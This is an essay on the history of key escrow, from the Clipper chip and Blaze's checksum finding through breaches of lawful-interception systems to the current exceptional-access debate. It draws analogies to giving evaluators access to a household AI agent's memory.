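In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, a device meant to let investigators with legal authority listen to encrypted phone calls while keeping everyone else out. People who want to inspect agents' memory face a similar problem. The chip relied on key escrow, which means keeping spare keys for an outsider. Hardly anyone bought the chip, and by the end of the decade the government had given up on key escrow. A better design could have avoided some causes of the failure, but others would affect any key escrow scheme.

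### What the government wanted

In 1992 the phone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls and fitted between a telephone's base and handset. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher, or method of scrambling data, that the government had approved. Until then police had rarely encountered encryption on wiretaps because it was expensive and hard to use. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), officials worried that criminals would use the device to thwart wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which designs ciphers for the government and intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative that police could decrypt. AT&T agreed to use it and recalled the original model.

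In return, the government became a customer. In *Clipper Encryption* (1993), a secret briefing for the White House, FBI director William Sessions described a plan to buy 9,000 of the boxes for about $9 million, probably with assets seized from criminals.

The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) set out the public version of the plan, in which Americans would get stronger encryption than DES and agencies with authority for a wiretap would still be able to understand what they recorded. The programme was voluntary, and the White House promised that it gave police no new legal powers. But the government could put pressure on manufacturers through export controls. Exporting encryption required a licence under the same laws that covered weapons, although Americans could use any kind within the country. A company that wanted to sell one product worldwide therefore had a reason to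 choose encryption that the government would let it export.

### How Clipper worked

Clipper used a cipher called Skipjack, which had an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits for DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack had 2^24, or about 16.8 million, times as many.

The NSA kept the Skipjack cipher secret and put it in a tamper-resistant chip. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the government, explained in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that if anyone could build a Skipjack device, people could leave out the escrow feature, giving criminals a government-grade cipher that police could not decrypt.

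Each chip had a permanent unit key. Two escrow agents would each hold one 80-bit component of it, and neither would release a component without proof of legal authority. Investigators would combine the components with an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. With only the first four bits, it looks like this:

```
first agent's component     1 0 1 1
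second agent's component    0 1 1 0
unit key                    1 1 0 1
```

A person with one component learns nothing about the key, because every bit could still be 0 or 1. A thief or a corrupt official would need both components.

The phones also agreed on a new session key for each call, and it was this key that encrypted the conversation. Before decrypting anything, the chips exchanged a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field containing a copy of the session key:

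| Part of the field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit number | 32 | Shows investigators which chip's key to ask for |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 | Lets investigators decrypt the call |
| Checksum | 16 | Lets the receiving chip test whether the field is valid |

Each chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips shared. Investigators with a court order would record the call, use the family key to read the unit number, and take that number to the two agents to get the unit key. They could then use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

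The escrow agents therefore released a key to the device, even if investigators needed only one call. A company warned NIST that anyone who obtained a unit key could decrypt everything the device had ever encrypted or would encrypt later. NIST replied that administrative rules would control the use of unit keys and that future chips could add technical limits. The equivalent for the household agent would be giving an evaluator who asks about one unconfirmed order a permanent key to the entire memory. The complete list of unit keys was even more sensitive. Sessions told the White House that the list gave access to every Clipper device and that unauthorized people could get in if it were compromised.

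### What Matt Blaze found

Matt Blaze had just started as a security researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when he read about Clipper in the *New York Times*. After an NSA team briefed the laboratory, the agency gave him samples of the Tessera card, a newer product that used a related chip to protect email and other data. The NSA agreed that he could publish his results.

Most critics questioned the secret cipher's strength or the government's trustworthiness with keys, but Blaze examined how the chip stopped people from using Skipjack without giving investigators a working access field. The receiving chip was supposed to decrypt a call only after it received a valid field. But it did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key in the field was genuine. In 1994 Blaze found that it relied on the checksum, which had only 65,536 possible values,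 few enough that a call could go through with an access field useless to investigators.

The checksum was only 16 bits long because of a compromise over space, according to a government fact sheet reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994). Manufacturers had opposed any checksum, since an error on a noisy line could make a call fail, but they eventually accepted one if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 of those bits. Early plans had a 25-bit unit number, but the designers lengthened it to 32 bits so that several manufacturers could number their own chips, which left 16 bits for the checksum. The shorter unit number would have left room for a 23-bit checksum, which has about 8.4 million possible values.

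### Did Clipper still do its job?

The story reached the front page of the *New York Times*, and the government replied on 2 June 1994 with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. Officials pointed out that the finding did not help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper users. They said the designers had known about the weakness and accepted it because exploiting it took too much time and trouble. Blaze's draft put the delay at 28 minutes, which is too long to wait at the start of a phone call. Anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow. NIST concluded that Clipper had met its "basic design objective" of giving people secure calls while preserving lawful wiretaps.

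An AT&T spokesman went further and told the newsletter CyberWire Dispatch (1994) that the problem existed only in the prototype card Blaze had tested, not in Clipper phones. An unnamed NSA source, however, called the paper "a major embarrassment for the program". The official fact sheet does not support AT&T's claim, since it defends the 16-bit checksum in the phones as adequate and promises stronger safeguards in the cards.

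NIST was right that users' privacy was intact, and right about ordinary phone calls. But the standard also covered faxes and computer data sent over phone lines, where the delay mattered less because a sender might be willing to wait.

The rest of the reply is harder to accept. According to NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), one purpose of the checksum was to ensure that nobody had modified, deleted or replaced the field without authorization. The NSA had also kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could use the cipher without escrow, but Blaze had shown that a user could do so without learning how Skipjack worked.

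The point about simpler alternatives also weakened the government's case. The White House had justified Clipper partly by the danger from terrorists and drug dealers, but NIST was now arguing that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would not use it. Clipper could still have caught careless criminals, who may well be the majority, but only if it had been in so many phones that people used it without thinking. When members of the public had said earlier that criminals would avoid the standard, NIST answered that it hoped for widespread use, but Clipper never reached a mass market.

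### The 1997 report on key recovery

By 1997 the government had moved on to other forms of escrow under the name "key recovery". Many of the new proposals worked in software and left the keys with private companies. Eleven cryptographers and security experts, including Blaze, examined what all such schemes had in common. Their paper, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), argued that the main difficulties came from what the government was asking for and that no design would remove them.

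Police wanted access to communications as well as stored files, anywhere in the world, at any hour and without the owner finding out. US rules required a recovery agent to respond within two hours, and a British proposal allowed one hour. A company that has to respond that quickly cannot leave its keys in a vault that takes several people a day to open, so someone who can get at them must always be on duty. The company must also keep the keys for years, because investigators may ask about an old message.

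#### Insiders and thieves

The staff who operate a key recovery system can misuse their access, as people with access to an agent's memory could. With ordinary security, the owner of the data may notice that something is wrong. Key recovery removes that protection because it is designed to work without the owner's knowledge.

An attacker who stole a recovery agent's own key might be able to unlock every customer's data, rather than one person's. Splitting keys between two agents, as Clipper did, makes theft harder, but Abelson and colleagues estimated that it at least doubles the agents' costs. The parts must also be reassembled quickly when police ask, and both the system that does this and the assembled key are new targets for attackers.

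Key recovery also makes old conversations less safe. Two phones can agree on a key for a call and destroy it when they hang up, after which nobody can decrypt a recording, including the people who spoke. This property, called forward secrecy, is impossible if police must be able to decrypt the recording a year later.

#### Complexity and scale

To answer one request, a recovery agent has to do eight things:

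- confirm that the person asking is really a police officer
- confirm that the court order is genuine
- match it to the right user and data
- check the dates it covers
- recover the key or the data
- put the result in the required format
- send it securely to the right people
- keep a record

Key escrow agents would have had to verify each request and release the right key within two hours. That isn't very hard for a clerk who knows the officers in one town, but the United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might send requests, and agents would have had to support over 800 encryption products. An agent in another country would have had to judge an unfamiliar court order from a stranger by the same deadline. Abelson and colleagues thought it inevitable that some agents would release the wrong key or fall for a forged request. A thief who stole an officer's digital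 signature key could use it to make convincing requests for many other keys.

They also expected flaws in the software. Even simple encryption systems often turn out to have serious mistakes, and a recovery feature adds many more parts that can interact. Most escrow designs published by then had shown weaknesses after they were first implemented, including designs from the NSA, which may have had the best cryptographers in the world.

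One way to limit the damage is to release a key for a single session instead of a master key for a person or device. This fixes the problem with Clipper's unit keys, but investigators then have to return to the escrow agent for every call, so there are more requests to check and the system is more complicated. Abelson and colleagues found throughout that designers could usually lower the risk, but only by raising the cost.

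#### Cost

Encryption was becoming nearly free because a program could do it on a computer the user already owned. Key recovery, however, needed secure buildings, trusted staff around the clock, and officials to certify and inspect the recovery agents. In Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997), Blaze complained that key recovery took a technology "we know how to do essentially for free" and made it expensive. NIST had estimated that Clipper's escrow system, a voluntary scheme with two escrow agents, would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Abelson and colleagues suggested that a worldwide system might cost many billions of dollars, but they gave no detailed calculation and said that nobody had yet produced a workable model of the costs.

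Users would have paid for most of this and gained little. A business, or a household like Ines and Rob's, may want a spare key to its stored files. But it would keep that key somewhere it controlled, and it would not need access within two hours or want anyone to use the key secretly. There was no demand for spare keys to phone calls, because someone whose call fails can ring again with a new key.

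A year later, the second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), called the central finding "substantively unchallenged". The experts were judging their own work, but their assessment is consistent with what the government did next. The finding does depend on the government's requirements. A keyholder who served one company, could take a week to reply and had to notify the owner would avoid many of these problems. Abelson and colleagues were less hopeful about small concessions, and doubted that even a one-day deadline would make a worldwide system manageable.

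### What was peculiar to Clipper, and what was not

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper. Blaze thinks it may have hastened the end but that key escrow would have failed anyway. He is probably right, because nearly all the companies and individuals who wrote to NIST had opposed the standard before his discovery, and the later software schemes, which did not use Clipper's access field, failed too.

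A second version could have fixed both the checksum and the unit keys that opened a device's whole history. It would still have needed a large store of sensitive keys, which Blaze lists first among the problems that no implementation could solve. Any escrow system has this problem, and its store of keys becomes more valuable to a thief as more people use the system.

#### The secret cipher

Of the 22 industry organisations that commented on the standard, 15 objected to the secrecy of its algorithm, Skipjack, as did 193 of the 276 individuals. The figure for individuals overstates how many people reached this view independently, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded most of the messages. But the objection was reasonable, since outsiders could not test Skipjack and had to rely on a few experts the government allowed to examine it.

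Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, was kept secret because anyone can write a program that uses a public cipher without escrow. Later escrow proposals could use public ciphers, but the government would then have needed another way to stop people from doing this. Keeping Skipjack secret might not have worked for long. NIST cited estimates that the chip could resist for one to four years against a specialised laboratory with $1 million to $4 million to spend.

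#### Too few buyers

AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with Clipper, a telephone security device that sold for more than $1,000. Sessions considered that cheap because the secure phones the government already used cost about twice as much, but it was a lot of money for private customers, who could increasingly get encryption as software. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major buyer, and most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

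The price of special hardware was specific to Clipper, and Blaze thinks it was enough by itself to make Clipper fail. But a cheaper software version would still have required customers to accept an extra risk for a feature that mainly benefited the police. Few would choose it over a similar product without escrow, so any voluntary scheme is likely to struggle unless its users also benefit.

#### Resistance abroad

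Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys were held by two agents chosen by the US Attorney General. Eight industry organisations told NIST that the standard would make American companies less competitive abroad. NIST replied, correctly, that the companies could keep making other encryption products, but this did not make Clipper more attractive.

Spreading the keys among several countries might have satisfied foreign governments, but each would then have needed agents it trusted and rules for handling the others' requests. Any escrow for a product that people use across borders has this problem, though it would be much smaller for a system that stays within one country or company. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), which revisited the subject when governments renewed their demands, attributes the final retreat to resistance from some allies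 and pressure from industry during the internet boom.

#### Politics and export rules

The US government never made escrow compulsory. When people told NIST that the standard might be a first step towards banning other encryption, it answered that the administration would not propose a law to limit the technology. The government's main source of pressure was therefore export licences. As Kehl and colleagues describe, officials offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they agreed to retain the keys. The offer became less persuasive as foreign firms began selling comparable products and experts began to predict that American companies would lose billions of dollars in sales. Opponents included civil liberties groups, technology companies and politicians on both the left and right. In September 1999 the White House removed almost all restrictions on exporting retail encryption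 products.

This part of the failure was specific to the 1990s. A government with a stronger majority, or one facing a less profitable industry, might have passed a law requiring key escrow. That would have solved the shortage of domestic buyers, but it would not have made the keys easier to protect.

#### Did the police lose their wiretaps?

The lack of escrow does not seem to have crippled investigations. Blaze's 2011 retrospective cites the federal government's then-latest annual wiretap report, in which six of 3,194 wiretaps ran into encryption, and encryption never prevented investigators from getting the evidence. His explanation is that encryption protects data in transit, but police can usually get the readable text or the key from a computer by other means.

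The figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only wiretaps that went ahead, and police may not have bothered to request ones they expected to fail. They also date from before many popular messaging apps used end-to-end encryption. Still, they show that the collapse officials feared in 1993 did not happen in the decade after they abandoned escrow.

Clipper provides much less evidence about the dangers described in the 1997 report, because so few people used it that no thief or corrupt official had a large collection of its keys to target. That evidence has to come from systems where built-in access was deployed, such as the telephone networks that the law required to support wiretaps.

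## What has happened where access was required by law?

Since 1994 the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required American phone companies to be able to tap a customer's calls when a court orders it, and many other countries have similar rules. Email companies have their own systems for answering court orders. In at least three publicly known cases, intruders reached such systems.

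### The Greek prime minister's phone

In March 2005 Vodafone's Greek subsidiary told the government that somebody had been tapping the prime minister's mobile phone through the company's network. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece*, the taps targeted more than 100 state officials, including many senior members of the cabinet, and sent their calls to 14 prepaid phones. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) also lists peace activists, the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy among the targets. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how much the intruders heard.

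The intruders used a feature meant for the police. The Swedish company Ericsson made Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect calls, and supplied lawful wiretapping for them in two parts. One part copied a suspect's calls to a police line, and the other was a management program where staff entered each court order. Vodafone had received the first part in a software upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the second. The management program would have kept its own list of authorised taps, which staff could have compared with the taps actually running. Without it, Vodafone could tap its customers but lacked the usual way of checking who was using the feature. A Greek decree on lawful interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone ordered the intruders' software removed.

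In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate what looked like an ordinary fault, and Ericsson found the unauthorised program, which had been in place for about seven months. Vodafone quickly removed it, which almost certainly warned the intruders before the police could trace the phones receiving the calls. The company also lost access logs in an upgrade and destroyed visitor records on its normal schedule while the investigation was under way. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million, and the company called the fine "illegal, unfair and baseless" (Middleton, 2006, *Vodafone Greece fined Eur76m over tapping scandal*).

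It is still not certain who did it. The Intercept (2015) attributed the operation to the CIA and the NSA after interviewing more than two dozen people and examining documents leaked by Edward Snowden. That same year, a Greek investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy employee (Greek Reporter, 2015), and a prosecutor later proposed trying him for spying. If the attribution is right, an ally's intelligence services used the equipment against the government it was supposed to serve.

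Costas Tsalikidis, the engineer in charge of planning Vodafone's network, died the day before the government learned of the taps. The first official investigation concluded that he had hanged himself. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held that Greece had failed to investigate his death adequately. Nobody has established that he had any part in the tapping.

### Google's list of surveillance targets

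Google kept a database about the court orders it received for its users' data. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google announced that it had detected an attack from China in mid-December 2009. The attackers had stolen intellectual property from Google and had targeted at least twenty other large companies. The announcement did not mention the database.

The magazine Computerworld soon reported, citing a single anonymous source, that the attackers had reached the system Google used to comply with search warrants. The security expert Bruce Schneier had used this rumour as the starting point for an essay, but in *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google* (Schneier, 2010) he doubted it and wrote that nobody had confirmed it.

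The story gained better support three years later, when Nakashima (2013), in *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data*, cited current and former US officials who said the attackers had reached years' worth of information about surveillance targets. The attackers apparently wanted to learn which Chinese agents in the United States the Americans had identified. A government that knows this can withdraw those agents or use them to pass on false information. According to iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*, the data included orders issued under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which are among the most secret orders American courts issue.

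This evidence is weaker than that from the Greek case because the officials were anonymous, Google declined to comment, and it was unclear how much the attackers had learned. The Hacker News' *Chinese hackers who breached Google in 2010 gained access* (2013) also reports that the FBI found no evidence that anyone had used the data to harm national security.

Still, the case points to an easily missed risk, which is that the records an overseer has to keep of its requests are themselves sensitive. Someone who read a log of memory inspections could learn that an investigator had opened Ines's entries in the household agent, even if the log contained none of the entries.

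### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had entered the networks of several American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. They might have had access for months to the systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. China has denied responsibility.

The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed much of this in a joint statement on 13 November. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. They had also copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected companies.

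The official account of how investigators found the campaign is incomplete. Jen Easterly, then the head of CISA, wrote in January 2025 that the agency's staff had earlier noticed the same hackers on federal networks, and that this helped investigators uncover the wider operation. The joint statement does not say how the hackers reached the wiretap information, or whether they used the wiretap equipment to listen to anyone. Claims that the hackers got in through that equipment therefore go beyond the official findings.

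After the discovery, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. The FBI had complained for years that such encryption keeps it from reading messages. It now recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that still lets a company comply with a court order.

CALEA also requires phone companies to prevent unauthorised use of their wiretap systems. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the companies, ruled that the requirement gave the companies a legal duty to secure their networks. The commission, under new leadership, withdrew the ruling that November, arguing that it had misread the law and that the companies were already improving their security voluntarily.

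### Would the intruders have succeeded anyway?

The Greek case is the strongest evidence against built-in access, because the intruders copied calls using a function already in the switches. Without it, they would have had to build far more themselves. But Vodafone's interception system was incomplete, and defenders of lawful access can reasonably reply that a complete one, with regular comparisons between court orders and active taps, might have exposed the intruders sooner. It might also have failed to detect them, since they took great care to hide their changes from Vodafone's staff.

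At Google and the American phone companies, the attackers also took things unrelated to lawful access, such as intellectual property and ordinary call records. They would have done serious damage even if the companies had no systems for handling court orders. Those systems gave them information about investigations as well. Any company that answers court orders will hold some of that information, but it can choose how much to keep in one place and for how long.

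Three cases prove that capable attackers go after access systems. They can't tell anyone how often the attacks succeed, because the public sees only some of the breaches:

```
known breaches = all breaches × share discovered × share made public
```

The Greek and Google cases suggest that the true number of breaches is higher than the three known. The Greek intruders might have gone unnoticed for much longer if their update had worked, and the public learned about the breach of Google's database from anonymous officials more than three years after the attack. If investigators discovered half of all breaches and half of those became public, three known cases would mean about twelve in total, but nobody knows the real shares.

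The number of systems that have run safely is just as uncertain. American courts have authorised tens of thousands of wiretaps since 1994, and most phone companies have never reported an intruder in the equipment that carries them out. In the three decades before Salt Typhoon, no intrusion on that scale into American wiretap systems became public. This counts in favour of lawful interception, since it suggests that a system can produce evidence for years without an obvious disaster. But a company that has not found an intruder may not have looked hard, and Vodafone's network would have seemed safe throughout the second half of 2004.

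### Britain's order to Apple

The phone companies had to build a way to tap calls, but Britain's order to Apple concerned data that the company already stored, which makes it a closer parallel to agent memory. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to be able to assist with surveillance. The authorities still need a separate warrant or other authorisation to get data. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary may give a notice if she considers it necessary and proportionate and a Judicial Commissioner approves. A notice can require a company to remove encryption it has applied, and can cover things done outside the United Kingdom. Companies that receive one must keep it secret.

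The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple encrypts 15 categories of iCloud data end to end by default, including passwords and health data. For ten others, such as photos, notes, files and device backups, Apple normally holds the encryption keys. Advanced Data Protection extends end-to-end encryption to these ten and keeps the keys on the user's devices.

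Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users on 21 February 2025, according to Hougen's *Apple Removes Advanced Data Protection for UK Users*. It could not switch the setting off remotely for existing users, so it said they would have to do so themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts. Messages sent through iMessage remained end-to-end encrypted. But a British household that kept a copy of its agent's memory files in iCloud Drive could no longer turn on the setting to keep Apple from reading them.

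Apple said it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. Withdrawing the setting is consistent with that, because it created no new access system. The withdrawal left the people affected in the same position as iCloud users who had never turned the setting on, so Apple keeps keys that some of its customers would rather it didn't have.

The withdrawal did not end the dispute. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports a court filing which stated that the order reached iCloud customers anywhere in the world. American politicians objected, and Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, written by one of the organisations challenging the powers in court, sets out what followed. The main dates are these:

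| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | The Washington Post reports the order |
| 21 February 2025 | Apple stops offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users |
| 7 April 2025 | The tribunal refuses to keep the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret |
| 19 August 2025 | The US director of national intelligence says Britain has agreed to drop its demand |
| 1 October 2025 | The Financial Times reports a new order, issued in September; it reportedly targets British users |
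| Later in 2025 | The tribunal dismisses Apple's first claim because circumstances have changed |
| July 2026 | Apple brings a second claim |
| 19 November 2026 | The tribunal confirms that Apple has received a notice |

For almost two years the British government would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple a notice. In February, the ICO's decision in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) allowed it to refuse a freedom of information request on that basis. Then, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected the argument that confirming the notice would damage national security. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings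 to newspapers about the notice.

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, but the tribunal has not fixed a date. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, including that the power does not reach interception outside the United Kingdom and that the government may not use it to regulate how much security a company offers its customers. The judges said they could decide these two grounds in public. The contents of the notice remain secret, although the tribunal may later release some of them.

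### What police say they are losing

After the ruling, a government spokesperson defended the notice in a statement quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The spokesperson said that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals should not be beyond the reach of the law. A judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home or car, and the government argues that online data should be no different. The spokesperson added that Apple had helped police for years and that the notice simply required it to remain able to do so.

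The comparison with a house search is fair for the warrant, which names its target or describes what it covers. The notice is different because it affects the security of every customer who might have used the setting, and no judge will ever consider most of them. But the government's argument about continuity is reasonable, because police could get a suspect's iCloud backup before Advanced Data Protection existed, and a company can end that access for everyone by changing a product, without any elected body having a say.

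Messages and stored files can be valuable evidence. In 2020 French and Dutch police gained access to EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals. Three years later Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that the operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide. The police did this without a law requiring EncroChat to build in access, so opponents of such laws can cite the case too. But such operations are rare and expensive, and they are little help to a local detective with one locked phone.

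Child protection groups make a related argument about the reports that companies send them. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects these reports in the United States, received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. It attributed part of the drop to end-to-end encryption at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and part to a change that combined reports about the same incident. Adjusting for that change brings the 2024 total to 29.2 million incidents, still a large drop. But most of these reports come from companies scanning their own services, and a court-ordered access system would not replace them. Many of the reports also never lead to an investigation.

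The best-known figure for blocked investigations was wrong. In January 2018, FBI director Christopher Wray said that in one year the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 phones and other devices that it had legal authority to search. That May, the Washington Post reported that the FBI had counted many devices more than once and that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI blamed the overcount on a programming error.

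Even a correct count would show only how many devices stayed locked, because investigators may find the same evidence elsewhere. In 2016 the Justice Department went to court to make Apple help open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the case when an outside company opened the phone. The department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not tried every available option before going to court.

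Wiretap figures give the police a stronger case now than when Blaze cited them in 2011. In the federal courts' report for 2019, encryption affected more than 400 of about 3,200 wiretaps, and investigators could not read the messages in most of those cases. That is far more than the six in Blaze's figures, but the report doesn't show how many suspects escaped conviction as a result.

Some successes are also secret. An intelligence agency that prevents an attack by reading a suspect's backup has good reason not to reveal how, so the public can't count that case in favour of access. An agency that has lost control of its own access system can also keep that secret, as can a company that has discovered an intruder and would rather not tell its customers.

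Much of this secrecy seems unnecessary. A former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2025 that the agencies need to be more open to keep public support. Two of GCHQ's technical officials wrote in 2018 that the details of any access scheme would probably become public anyway, and that criminals would not just switch to another service once they knew. The Apple case gives some support to the case for openness. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the government produced no assessment showing that the tribunal's disclosures in April 2025 had damaged national security. If the government can safely confirm an order to one of the world's largest companies, it could probably also publish how many investigations such orders have helped and how many breaches of access systems it knows about.

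## Can an access mechanism be built that stays secure?

The intruders in Greece and the United States got into particular access systems, and a better design might have kept them out. Since 2015, cryptographers, intelligence officials and policy groups have tried to work out what a more secure system would need, and several have published designs.

### The sceptics' case

In July 2015, the FBI's director and Britain's prime minister were both demanding access to encrypted messages. Abelson and colleagues replied with *Keys under doormats*. Many of the 15 computer scientists who wrote it had worked on the 1997 report on key recovery. They did not object to police carrying out lawful surveillance orders, but they expected any system that guaranteed access to cause three general problems.

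An access mechanism would undo good security practice. Companies would have to give up forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each key after use, which they had been adopting. Many services had also begun to use one temporary key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An outsider with a copy of such a key can forge messages as well as read them, which would presumably weaken the messages as evidence in court.

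An access mechanism would also add complexity. Phone companies that support wiretaps tend to use similar equipment, but access to internet services would involve hundreds of thousands of developers around the world. Police would normally use the mechanism in secret, which would make it harder to test. Security concessions like this can cause problems for years. In 2015, websites still had weaknesses from the American export rules of the 1990s because their operators didn't want to shut out visitors with old software.

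As in 1997, it would also create concentrated targets, because nobody can practically keep keys offline or split them among several people if police expect rapid access. Abelson and colleagues applied the same analysis to systems that give police direct access to unencrypted data.

The greatest obstacle may be legal. Someone would have to decide which governments get access. For example, if people in China use a British company's messaging app, must the company give the Chinese police access too? Giving each country its own key doesn't solve the problem, since people travel with their phones.

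Abelson and colleagues accepted that escrow works tolerably well inside one company or one well-regulated industry. Many companies keep spare keys to their employees' laptops, and a fraud investigator can demand one from a bank's chief executive. But Abelson and colleagues argued that this kind of escrow does not extend to the whole world. They compared guaranteed access to a rule that every aircraft must be controllable from the ground. Such a rule would be useful in a hijacking, but they said nobody takes the idea seriously because of its cost and danger.

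They could criticise only the general demand, because neither government had said exactly what it wanted. They therefore asked for concrete technical requirements that outsiders could examine for flaws and hidden costs, and advised legislators to reject the idea until those requirements were available. The request was reasonable, and it left open the possibility that someone would produce a design that passed this examination.

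### Eight questions for any proposal

Three years later, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). According to the report, a proposal would have to explain how well its approach would work and how it would affect security, privacy, civil liberties and commerce. It would also have to explain who would pay, whether the approach fits existing law, how it would work across borders, and who would oversee it.

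The most useful parts cover what happens if someone steals the credentials that give access: whether anyone can detect the theft, whether the company can cancel the credentials, and how many people's data the thief could reach in the meantime. The committee also wanted audits that would reveal both misuse and authorised uses with unintended effects, such as harm to a particular group. On effectiveness, it noted that the FBI reportedly paid about $1 million to open the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. That price may be acceptable for one phone but not for thousands.

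The framework's main weakness is that it gives no way to weigh the answers. According to the National Academies, an access mechanism always weakens security somewhat and the lack of one always hampers investigations somewhat, but nobody can measure either effect precisely. A police chief and a privacy campaigner could agree on all eight answers and still disagree about what to do. The committee heard three technical proposals and used them to test its questions, but its task did not include judging them.

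### A silent participant

The two GCHQ officials who expected the details of any access scheme to become public also suggested how one might work. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018) conceded much of the sceptics' case. They called a global key held by governments "catastrophically dumb" and accepted that police can't expect access every time. They wanted outside experts to review any design and the public to know how much governments use it.

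Their six principles begin by requiring legal authorisation, a legitimate need and the lack of a less intrusive method. An employee of the company should carry out each request, which limits how many the government can make. Access should not fundamentally change how much users have to trust the company. They proposed a minimum legal standard that a government would have to meet before foreign companies accepted its requests. The British government has since used the principles to frame its dealings with technology companies, according to *Written testimony of Chloe Squires, Director National Security, Home Office*.

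One of Levy and Robinson's principles was that companies should not knowingly remove access that helps protect the public if customers get no real benefit. The condition about customer benefit has since become more important, because the dispute over Apple's encrypted backups is partly about who decides what counts as a benefit.

For encrypted chats, they suggested that the company could silently add the police to a conversation. Early digital telephone exchanges often handled wiretaps similarly, using their conference-call function. The messages would still be encrypted from end to end, but the police would receive them too. This avoids a central store of keys, and it would presumably reach only messages sent after the police joined.

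The proposal does require the app to hide the new participant. In an open letter reproduced in Privacy International's *Ghosts in Your Machine* (2019), a coalition of organisations, researchers and companies called this a serious threat to security and human rights. Users rely on the app to tell them who is in a conversation, and it would sometimes mislead them. That is hard to reconcile with Levy and Robinson's own principle about trust. Schneier's *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal* (2019) restated the general objection that adding a way to eavesdrop makes a system less secure. An intruder who gained control of the function could use it too, as the intruders in Greece used Vodafone's.

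Levy and Robinson anticipated the proposal that police hack suspects' devices instead. They argued that a government that relies on hacking has to keep a stock of undisclosed software flaws, while the people who favor hacking also want it to report flaws so that companies can fix them. Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, objects to both hacking and silent participants because neither leaves a record that could be used to hold the police to account. He would prefer an openly acknowledged mechanism in which each use applies to one device and is recorded in a public log.

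### Phones that the police already have

In 2019 a group of former officials, civil rights advocates and computer scientists tried to find a part of the problem they could agree on. The group included a former FBI general counsel and two of the scientists behind *Keys under doormats*. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) explains why they separated data in transit, such as messages being sent, from stored data.

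The group found no promising way to open messages in transit without breaking forward secrecy and creating a large target for attackers, and it recommended against policy changes in that area for now. Stored data is different because its owner needs to open it again, so some way of recovering the key has to remain available.

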